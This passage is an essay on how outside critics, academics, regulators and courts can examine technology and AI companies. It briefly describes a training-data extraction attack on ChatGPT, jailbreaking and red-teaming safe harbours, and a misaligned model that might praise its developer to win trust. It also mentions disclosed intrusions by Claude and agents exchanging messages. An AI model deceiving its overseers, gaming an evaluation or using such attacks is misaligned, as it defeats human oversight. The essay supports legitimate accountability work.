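Claude's favourable verdict is poor evidence because Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its instructions and chose what it could read. The assessment was also about whether models like Claude are dangerous. A well-behaved model might call it largely faithful, but so might a misaligned one that wanted people to trust it. A company could also run a model repeatedly and publish the review it liked best. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but publishing every run would rule it out.

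The criticisms are more useful, because people with access can check them against the records. Claude has no shares or promotion at stake, and it can search far more material in 24 minutes than a person could. Anthropic could therefore treat such a review as a list of things for people to investigate, but it would be a mistake to count it as a second opinion on whether the company is safe.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not when it came out. Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that in the trustees' place he would at least ask for one next time. METR reviewed parts of the report, and the trustees may have thought that was enough. But METR worked under an agreement with Anthropic, which could have vetoed its review of misalignment. If the Trust commissioned a review, it could choose the reviewer and include the section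 METR did not cover, where Anthropic decides that its benefits justify the risks.

### When licensed criticism changes a decision

When criticism worked, it usually helped managers do something they already wanted to do. Google wanted to fill a post, and Klein's developers wanted their software to run. People who questioned whether to go ahead at all had less success. Managers closed or limited the four markets, Ham ended the search for images, and Griffin launched Discovery. These few well-known cases aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that critics have more influence over how a company carries out a plan than over whether it does.

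Criticism is more likely to change the larger decision if it comes before the decision is made, if the critic does not depend on the decision-maker, and if the decision-maker has to reply in writing. Otherwise, it may do no more than reassure people. Suppose the directors in the earlier example hire a reviewer who objects to only 10% of flawed plans and never to sound ones. The reviewer's approval should lower their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 18%. If they treat the approval as if it came from the colleague who catches 80% of flawed plans, they will lower their estimate to 6%.

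The wording of the question also matters. To ask about a pause, a company could tell staff: "It is a year from now, and an inquiry has found that we should have stopped training this month. What evidence did it rely on that we already have today?" Staff should leave out anything that rivals or governments did, because people doing premortems tend to blame outside causes. Before the next training run, the chief executive would reply in writing and name a test result that would make the company stop. A prediction market would be less reliable here. Staff could bet on the chance of a serious incident if the company pauses and if it continues, but because the company would probably pause only after alarming news, pausing could look more dangerous even if it made everyone safer.

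For the chatbot that may be harming lonely users, the instruction could be: "We have withdrawn this product because months of use left some people lonelier. Write the announcement and list the data that convinced us." The company would then collect those data. Its lawyers may well object, because this kind of document hurt General Motors in court. A market would work better for this question than for a pause. Staff could bet on whether an outside analysis will find, by a set date, that heavy users have become lonelier than similar people who use the chatbot less. The bets couldn't be settled without the analysis, so a company that opened the market would also commit itself to having the analysis done.

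A review of the leadership should come from the outside directors, who could ask: "Our present strategy has turned out to be the company's worst mistake. What should we have done instead, and when was our last chance to do it?" This question keeps attention on the strategy, whereas the HBOS inquiry drifted into how the bank had treated Paul Moore. Someone from outside the company should collect the answers anonymously and give them to the directors without a summary from the chief executive's office. The directors could invite an employee who believes the strongest criticism to argue for it in person, then hear the chief executive's reply.

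## Academic access: research with and without the company's permission

Even a well-protected critic inside a company still works for it. A tenured professor can publish an embarrassing finding about the company and keep their job, but usually lacks the data. Academics can get data by collaborating with the company, using a legal right of access, or measuring the product from outside without asking.

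### Meta's election studies

Researchers at Meta began one of the largest such collaborations in 2020 to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Outside academics chose the questions and study designs, and their lead authors had the final say over the text. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings.

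Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from the company. They also declined to become temporary Meta employees, so they had no access to the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers.

The project's observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for others. Times Higher Education quotes a line from his commentary saying that such independence "is not independent at all".

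Michael Wagner described the limits on the academics' research in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta let them switch off existing features, but not design new ones that might make the platform less polarising. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether the earlier refusal was evasion or a misunderstanding.

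Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. They had a good reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and journals like them. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, produced headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for political division. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said they added to a growing body of research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Michael Wagner thought this claim went beyond what the papers showed.

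In one of the four papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Other users kept the usual algorithmic feed, in which the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower. The paper did not report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, some of them meant to demote untrustworthy news. Few readers could have noticed this omission, which Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Using a different Meta dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the changes could have been in effect.

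A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59. Without a 24% reduction it would have had about 78, so the algorithm's advantage would shrink from 41% to 22%. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Meta reversed several of the changes by early December. Outsiders cannot do the calculation properly because the public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 changes, from a leaked congressional memo.

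Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the emergency changes. Michael Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions but agreed that those conclusions applied to the algorithm in use at the time. The editor thought the paper needed a prominent caveat but no correction, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

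Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to look better in the study, and demoting election lies was good. But the academics had registered their plans in advance, while Meta had no duty to register changes to what they were studying. An AI company that updates a chatbot halfway through a study of its users could cause the same problem.

The company can also decline to repeat such a partnership, and Meta ran none for the 2024 election. Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

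### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to platform data for research in the public interest, so they no longer have to rely entirely on companies' goodwill. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) describe this as the first such right. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

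Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. For non-public data, such as records of what users saw or which posts the company removed, a regulator has to approve them as "vetted researchers". They must:

- belong to a research institution
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding
- show that they can keep the data secure
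- ask only for data they need to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections, children or public health, or to assess what the company is doing about one

Researchers can apply for data through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the company is based decides. That is usually Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025. If it approves the researchers, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company can then propose changes, go to mediation or challenge the request under Irish law, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The regulator can later withdraw access if the researchers break the conditions. So academics choose the question, as long as it concerns systemic risk, and the company cannot end the work just because it dislikes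 the results.

The procedure for non-public data opened in October 2025, and the first applicants struggled with it. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on the first day, with a colleague, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They were refused the following February because they had failed five of the seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) acknowledge their mistakes in *If at first you don’t succeed*. They failed to prove that they were university researchers because they had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not officially use. They write that they had prepared their request like a grant application, when they needed a legal filing with help from their universities' lawyers and security staff.

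Researchers had made almost 50 requests for Big Tech data by May 2026, but none had obtained any (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still approved none (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has announced only that it requested data to study Google's AI-written search summaries, although *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the group is already using vetted access to study them.

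Some of this delay is to be expected with a new law that gives outsiders access to sensitive records. A harder problem is that applicants have to specify data they have never seen. The law requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the catalogues so far superficial.

Researchers' right to access public data is older and has produced more. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Snurblog. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing research on public data. The decision confirmed that a platform cannot use its contract terms to ban qualified researchers from collecting public data automatically, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

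The law has only just begun to cover AI chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, but as a search engine, based on its 159.1 million EU search users. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027, and it is unclear how far they will cover ordinary conversations that involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators agree, a European academic could ask for the records needed to find out whether months of conversation leave some people lonelier, since the law covers risks to mental well-being. Otherwise, the academic may get little beyond data about search results. Either way, the law concerns services that people in the EU use, so it offers no obvious way to study a model that a company has not released.

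### Volkswagen on the road

One of the most successful outside tests of a company's product needed no data from the company. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. European diesels were known to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, and the ICCT expected American ones, which had to meet stricter limits, to do better. The budget was between $50,000 and $70,000, according to press reports.

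The engineers fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them around California. They also drove one to Seattle and back. The table gives the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, as a multiple of the US limit.

| Car | Emissions on the road, relative to the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta (2012) | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat (2013) | 5 to 20 times |
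| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on some rural uphill driving |

Both Volkswagens met the limit when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory. The engineers published these results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers or accusing anyone of cheating. They did not know why the cars behaved so differently on the road.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. California's regulator kept testing. In September 2015, with federal regulators threatening to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and turned up the emissions controls during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

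The ICCT chose the question, and Volkswagen could not stop the work, because anyone can rent a car and drive it. The study could also be small, because the law had already set a limit and researchers don't need a large sample to show that a car exceeds it 20 times over. The academics still needed a regulator with the power to keep cars off the market, and Volkswagen's admission came 16 months after publication. A manufacturer that expects tests like this has more reason to look for faults itself.

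Facebook was able to stop a comparable project because its users need accounts. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers shut the extension down. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its archive of political adverts and from CrowdTangle.

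Facebook said that the extension endangered privacy and that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to act. An FTC official replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had some reason for caution, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal had started with an academic collecting its users' data. But the Ad Observatory's volunteers had agreed to take part. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had also reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect information about the volunteers' friends.

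### Testing AI models without permission

AI researchers are somewhere between the two. Anyone can question a chatbot, much as anyone can rent a car, but the AI company can close a researcher's account.

In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 passages after spending about $200 on queries. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Soon afterwards, users who tried the same request received a warning that it might break OpenAI's terms.

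Companies' terms generally let people ask a model ordinary questions and publish the answers, but restrict testing for serious faults. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden people to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbade "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into giving harmful answers, without the company's permission. Both companies have invited selected outsiders to attack their models, sometimes for a reward, but the company decides who takes part and what they look for. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, and then banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing.

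In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. A *legal* safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a *technical* safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The technical one would have mattered more to Southen and the Ad Observatory, who lost their accounts without anyone going to court. More than 350 researchers and others signed a letter supporting the idea.

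A criminal looking for bomb-making instructions could claim to be doing research, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers beforehand, or give suspended researchers an impartial appeal. Either measure would give the company less control over who its critics are, though the company still wouldn't have to answer a researcher's questions or fix what they found.

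A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who reports it to one company may have no way to alert the rest. Longpre and a larger group of colleagues propose a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than software security, and a shared centre to pass each report to every affected developer. Software companies have handled security bugs in a similar way for decades.

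Safe harbours of this kind protect the tester, but Strauss and colleagues think companies probably also need some limit on their own liability if researchers are to get regular access to records of how people use AI products. Such a limit could make companies more forthcoming, but a broad exemption would leave injured users worse off.

Even with all these protections, a tester would learn how a model behaves but not how often its behaviour hurts anyone. An academic studying the lonely chatbot users could pose as one in hundreds of test conversations and record whether the model encourages seeing friends. They could also recruit volunteers and randomly ask half of them to stop using the chatbot for a month, or ask users to download and donate their chat histories. None of this requires the company's consent, as long as it doesn't close the academic's account.

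Outside studies that rely on volunteers can miss serious harms that affect only a small minority of users. At the rate of heightened attachment that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a study of 1,000 volunteers would include one or two such users on average, while the company's own records cover more than a million such users. People who are ashamed of how much they confide in a chatbot may also be the least likely to volunteer. The company could then cite a study that missed the problem as reassurance.

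When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, researchers can download the model and study it for years, and no one can stop them. But academics working without a company's permission can't study its unreleased models, and they can't infer from published models what its best internal system does. They can therefore say little about whether the company's next training run should go ahead.

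### Does company money change the findings?

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a study's funding affects its findings. For Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded by others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

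The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias probably enters when somebody picks a weak rival treatment for comparison or decides which results to publish. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products they already have reason to think will work, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the gap.

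Nobody has done an equivalent review for AI, though company funding is common in the field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Toronto. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed anyone's results. A professor may take a grant for work on faster chips and criticise the company elsewhere. But if AI resembles medicine, the main problem with a sponsored paper is that another question went unstudied, and checking the paper's methods will not reveal that. Company funding could also become a practical obstacle in Europe, where applicants for non-public data have to show that they are independent of commercial interests.

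### The case for collaborating anyway

Still, academics who refuse to work with companies give up evidence they can hardly get any other way. Only Meta could change what its users saw in their feeds and record what they did next. Article 40 provides data but does not let researchers run experiments on a platform. Weller said, however, that researchers have asked for the results of experiments companies run on their own users, which could be very revealing. Despite his criticism, Michael Wagner thought the academics had learned a great deal about how Meta works that they could not have learned otherwise. Collaboration also produced papers within about three years, while the legal route had yet to deliver any non-public data after nearly a year.

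The academics also had power in the partnership. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, they objected and Meta waited. The academics' contract let them publish whatever they found, and some findings were unwelcome to Meta, including strong political segregation in the news people saw on Facebook. A company that wants credible research has to give its partners some freedom, and they can bargain for more.

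Michael Wagner thinks independent researchers should not depend entirely on the company for a study's funding, and that they need the raw data, inside knowledge of how the platform works and a say in which papers come first. He also wants better protection for employees who give them information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would add independent funding and disclosure of companies' internal studies.

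For a study of lonely chatbot users, the contract could require the company to log every change to the model during the study and share the log with the academics. A foundation could pay for the study. The company could keep the right to remove personal data, but lose the right to withdraw once the first results are in. It has little reason to accept such terms if the alternative is no study. It would have more reason if academics could get the same records through a regulator, so Article 40 may be useful partly because companies would sign agreements to avoid it.

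## Courts, subpoenas and accident inquiries

A court, a legislative committee or an accident investigator can compel a company to hand over documents or give testimony, and can seek to have it punished if it refuses. A company may therefore have to give its records to an opponent's lawyer even if it would never sign a contract giving an academic broad access to them.

### Who can compel what

| | Discovery in a US lawsuit | Congressional subpoena | Official accident investigation |
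|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone with a legal claim that a judge allows to proceed | A committee, which in practice means the majority party | A permanent body, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), or a specially appointed commission |
| What it can reach | Documents and sworn testimony relevant to the claim | Anything relevant to a subject on which Congress could pass a law | Records, witnesses and physical evidence connected with the accident |
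| Main limits | Privilege, confidentiality orders and settlement | Politics, and the need for prosecutors or a court to enforce it | It begins only after something has gone wrong |
| Usual time | Years | Weeks or months if the company cooperates, years if it fights | A few months to about two years |

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot properly hide a test result by sending it to a lawyer. A judge can set the privilege aside if the client used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Congressional committees say the privilege does not bind them, though they often respect it.

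Companies can contest almost every request. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Anthropic asked a judge to stop music publishers from questioning Dario Amodei under oath and from making public the data it had taken from pirate libraries. The company said other employees knew more about the matter than Amodei. Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a similar case brought by authors, and a settlement usually ends the search for documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 The New York Times and 16 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked a court to penalise it. Plaintiffs can make such complaints only about documents they have some reason to think exist.

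Regulators can also issue subpoenas. In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. It then told Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies to testify. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it might obtain an internal study of lonely chatbot users, especially if the developer had advertised the chatbot as a good companion. It has less reason to ask whether Anthropic should be training its next model.

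### What the tobacco companies knew

In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the big US tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The following month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for a good deal of respectable science. But the industry's lawyers also chose "special projects" for it to fund, aiming to get evidence and expert witnesses that could help in court.

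The lawyers handled the companies' own research even more carefully. Brown & Williamson's lawyers arranged to receive scientific reports from its British parent company so that Brown & Williamson could claim privilege over them. In 1985 one of its lawyers marked research papers as "deadwood" to be removed from the files, and considered sending them to Britain. At Philip Morris, Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on this in 1983 and closed his laboratory the next year. The companies had asked whether their product was addictive and dangerous, and had got answers. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, wrote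 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

In April 1994, seven tobacco chief executives told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Yeaman's memo had stayed private for 31 years, but within weeks of the hearing newspapers were quoting it, because a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson had secretly copied thousands of pages. DeNoble's results came out after 11 years, when he testified to the same subcommittee.

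Minnesota sued the companies that August, together with the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota. Its lawyers wanted the companies' files as well as their money, and eventually obtained about 35 million pages. The judge found that the companies had abused privilege and ordered them to surrender some 39,000 documents they had withheld. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which declined to step in. A House committee, which had subpoenaed the same documents, put them online in April 1998. Minnesota settled in May for more than $6 billion, and the terms kept the files public. In November, 46 other states reached a settlement that required the companies to post their documents online. A library at the University of California, San Francisco now holds more than 14 million of them.

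Minnesota needed less than four years to get what smokers had been seeking since the first lawsuit in 1954. The tobacco companies routinely outspent individual smokers but could not exhaust a state's funds, so most of the delay was the wait for a plaintiff that could afford to keep going.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, used this evidence to find that the companies had conspired to deceive the public, and wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role". The companies paid very large sums and changed how they advertised, but they still sell cigarettes, even though a court established that they knew their product was deadly.

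### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Lawyers for both sides then questioned the people involved in Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which OpenAI had explained publicly only in a summary.

The *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, concerns a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to the outside directors about two years before. At the start of the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", referring to the discussions with the directors. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman, and he wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

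Musk's lawyer drew out these accusations. OpenAI's lawyer then asked how Sutskever knew they were true. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. One accusation was that Altman had lied to her about whether a colleague thought a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called Altman's removal rushed and blamed this on the board's inexperience.

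The deposition tested the memo better than anything the directors had done in secret, because a witness in a deposition has to answer a hostile lawyer who has read the documents. The testimony still had gaps, since Sutskever's own lawyer told him not to say how much his OpenAI shares had been worth.

At the 2026 trial, Helen Toner testified that the directors had been concerned about Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever said he had spent about a year collecting evidence and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

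After three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to PBS. Musk said he would appeal. No court decided whether Altman had been honest with his board, and none would have ruled on whether his strategy was sound. The public learned what came out in the case because a competitor had enough money for a long lawsuit and, by Altman's account, wanted to hobble OpenAI.

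### Asking a judge to stop development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they challenge include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

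Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its material from the companies' own leaders, so the plaintiffs didn't need a leak. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a document Anthropic filed that week for its planned sale of shares, which warned investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. The complaint says that the defendants are, unfortunately, "not wrong".

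This is the only lawsuit discussed here that directly asks for a halt, and it faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, although California's highest court has counted staff time an organisation spent countering the challenged practice as such a loss. The judge would also have to decide that developing advanced AI is unlawful or unfair, even though legislators have chosen to regulate it rather than ban it. None of the companies had responded in court by the day after the filing. A suit that eventually fails could still produce internal documents if it survives long enough, as Musk's did.

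### A subpoena for Anthropic

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, along with whatever else the company and Amodei know and "really think" about the subject. A committee could also ask for executives' messages to check Jacob Coxon's claim that they are more frightened in private than in public. The 1994 tobacco hearing is a reason to get those messages before the executives testify.

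Anthropic is unlikely to hand over the full report voluntarily. A British parliamentary committee asked for it on 27 November. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused for the same reason it had given for the redactions, and added that the information was commercially sensitive. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day and asked for a copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something was no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. British committees can formally order people to produce papers, but have little practical means of punishing those who refuse.

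Members of the US Congress have had similar trouble. A group including Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to Amodei about the three intrusions by Claude that Anthropic had disclosed, and complained that the company had not released the logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office called Anthropic's "unwillingness" to provide the requested information "deeply concerning". Another letter, to the Speaker of the House, requested hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath, according to Casar's office. As members of the minority, Democrats could not issue subpoenas.

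That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But its lawyers may hope to advise the companies, and letters from a few members don't show what a committee plans to do. It is uncertain whether anyone will subpoena the METR report.

Politics also affects which company has to answer questions. Curi thought the FTC's attention to Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors that the government would keep singling it out. A new majority could choose its targets just as selectively. An official can use a subpoena to expose a danger or to punish an opponent, and the company will call it punishment in both cases.

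### The cost in candour

People who expect a hostile lawyer to read their messages write fewer of them. General Motors taught its engineers to avoid words like "defect", and Sutskever used a self-deleting email. Google went further in 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory disputes, by setting its internal chats to disappear after a day unless an employee chose to keep them. In 2023 a judge told a jury it could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. The following year another judge, Amit Mehta, was "taken aback" by the trouble Google took to avoid leaving a paper trail.

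A safety team loses information when staff avoid putting what they see in writing. If the OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 had mentioned it only in conversation, the people handling the July outage would have had even less chance of finding out. The November lawsuit could similarly discourage public statements, because a cautious lawyer would now advise a chief executive to stop giving odds of disaster.

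Securities law, by contrast, encourages companies to disclose risks. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for leaving out an important one, which is probably part of why Anthropic described such extreme harm in its filing. But companies protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, so investors learn little about which ones worry the staff.

Aviation has made the best-known attempt to protect people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme, then handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots did not trust the agency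 that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. In return for a prompt report, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents.

Other arrangements protect different things, and each has a price.

| Protection | What people can do more safely | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's confidential reports | Admit a mistake before it kills someone | Some penalties, and the public's chance to learn who made the mistake |
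| Ban on using the NTSB's conclusions in damages suits | Help investigators find the cause | Bereaved families have to prove the cause again with their own experts |
| Confidential interviews, as in the Columbia inquiry | Criticise their own managers | Outsiders cannot check who said what |
| US rule that a later repair cannot be used to prove negligence | Fix a fault without appearing to admit guilt | Juries may never hear that the company changed the design |

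A similar system for AI would suit near misses such as the May warning, since every developer could learn from what happened at one company. Anonymity would be harder to provide. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year from a large industry, while a description of an unusual training run might fit only one or two AI companies. The protection would also need limits. If a company could make any document secret by filing it as a safety report, it would have the kind of protection from disclosure that Brown & Williamson's lawyers tried to create. Protecting the report but leaving the original test results open to discovery would avoid most of that problem, though staff would still have some reason to be careful about what they test.

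Accident inquiries avoid part of the conflict because they can move quickly, before memories fade and records disappear. The engineers' objections to launching Challenger came out in public hearings within about a month, while Yeaman's memo took 31 years to come out. But the Challenger disaster happened in front of television cameras, and the president appointed a commission within a week.
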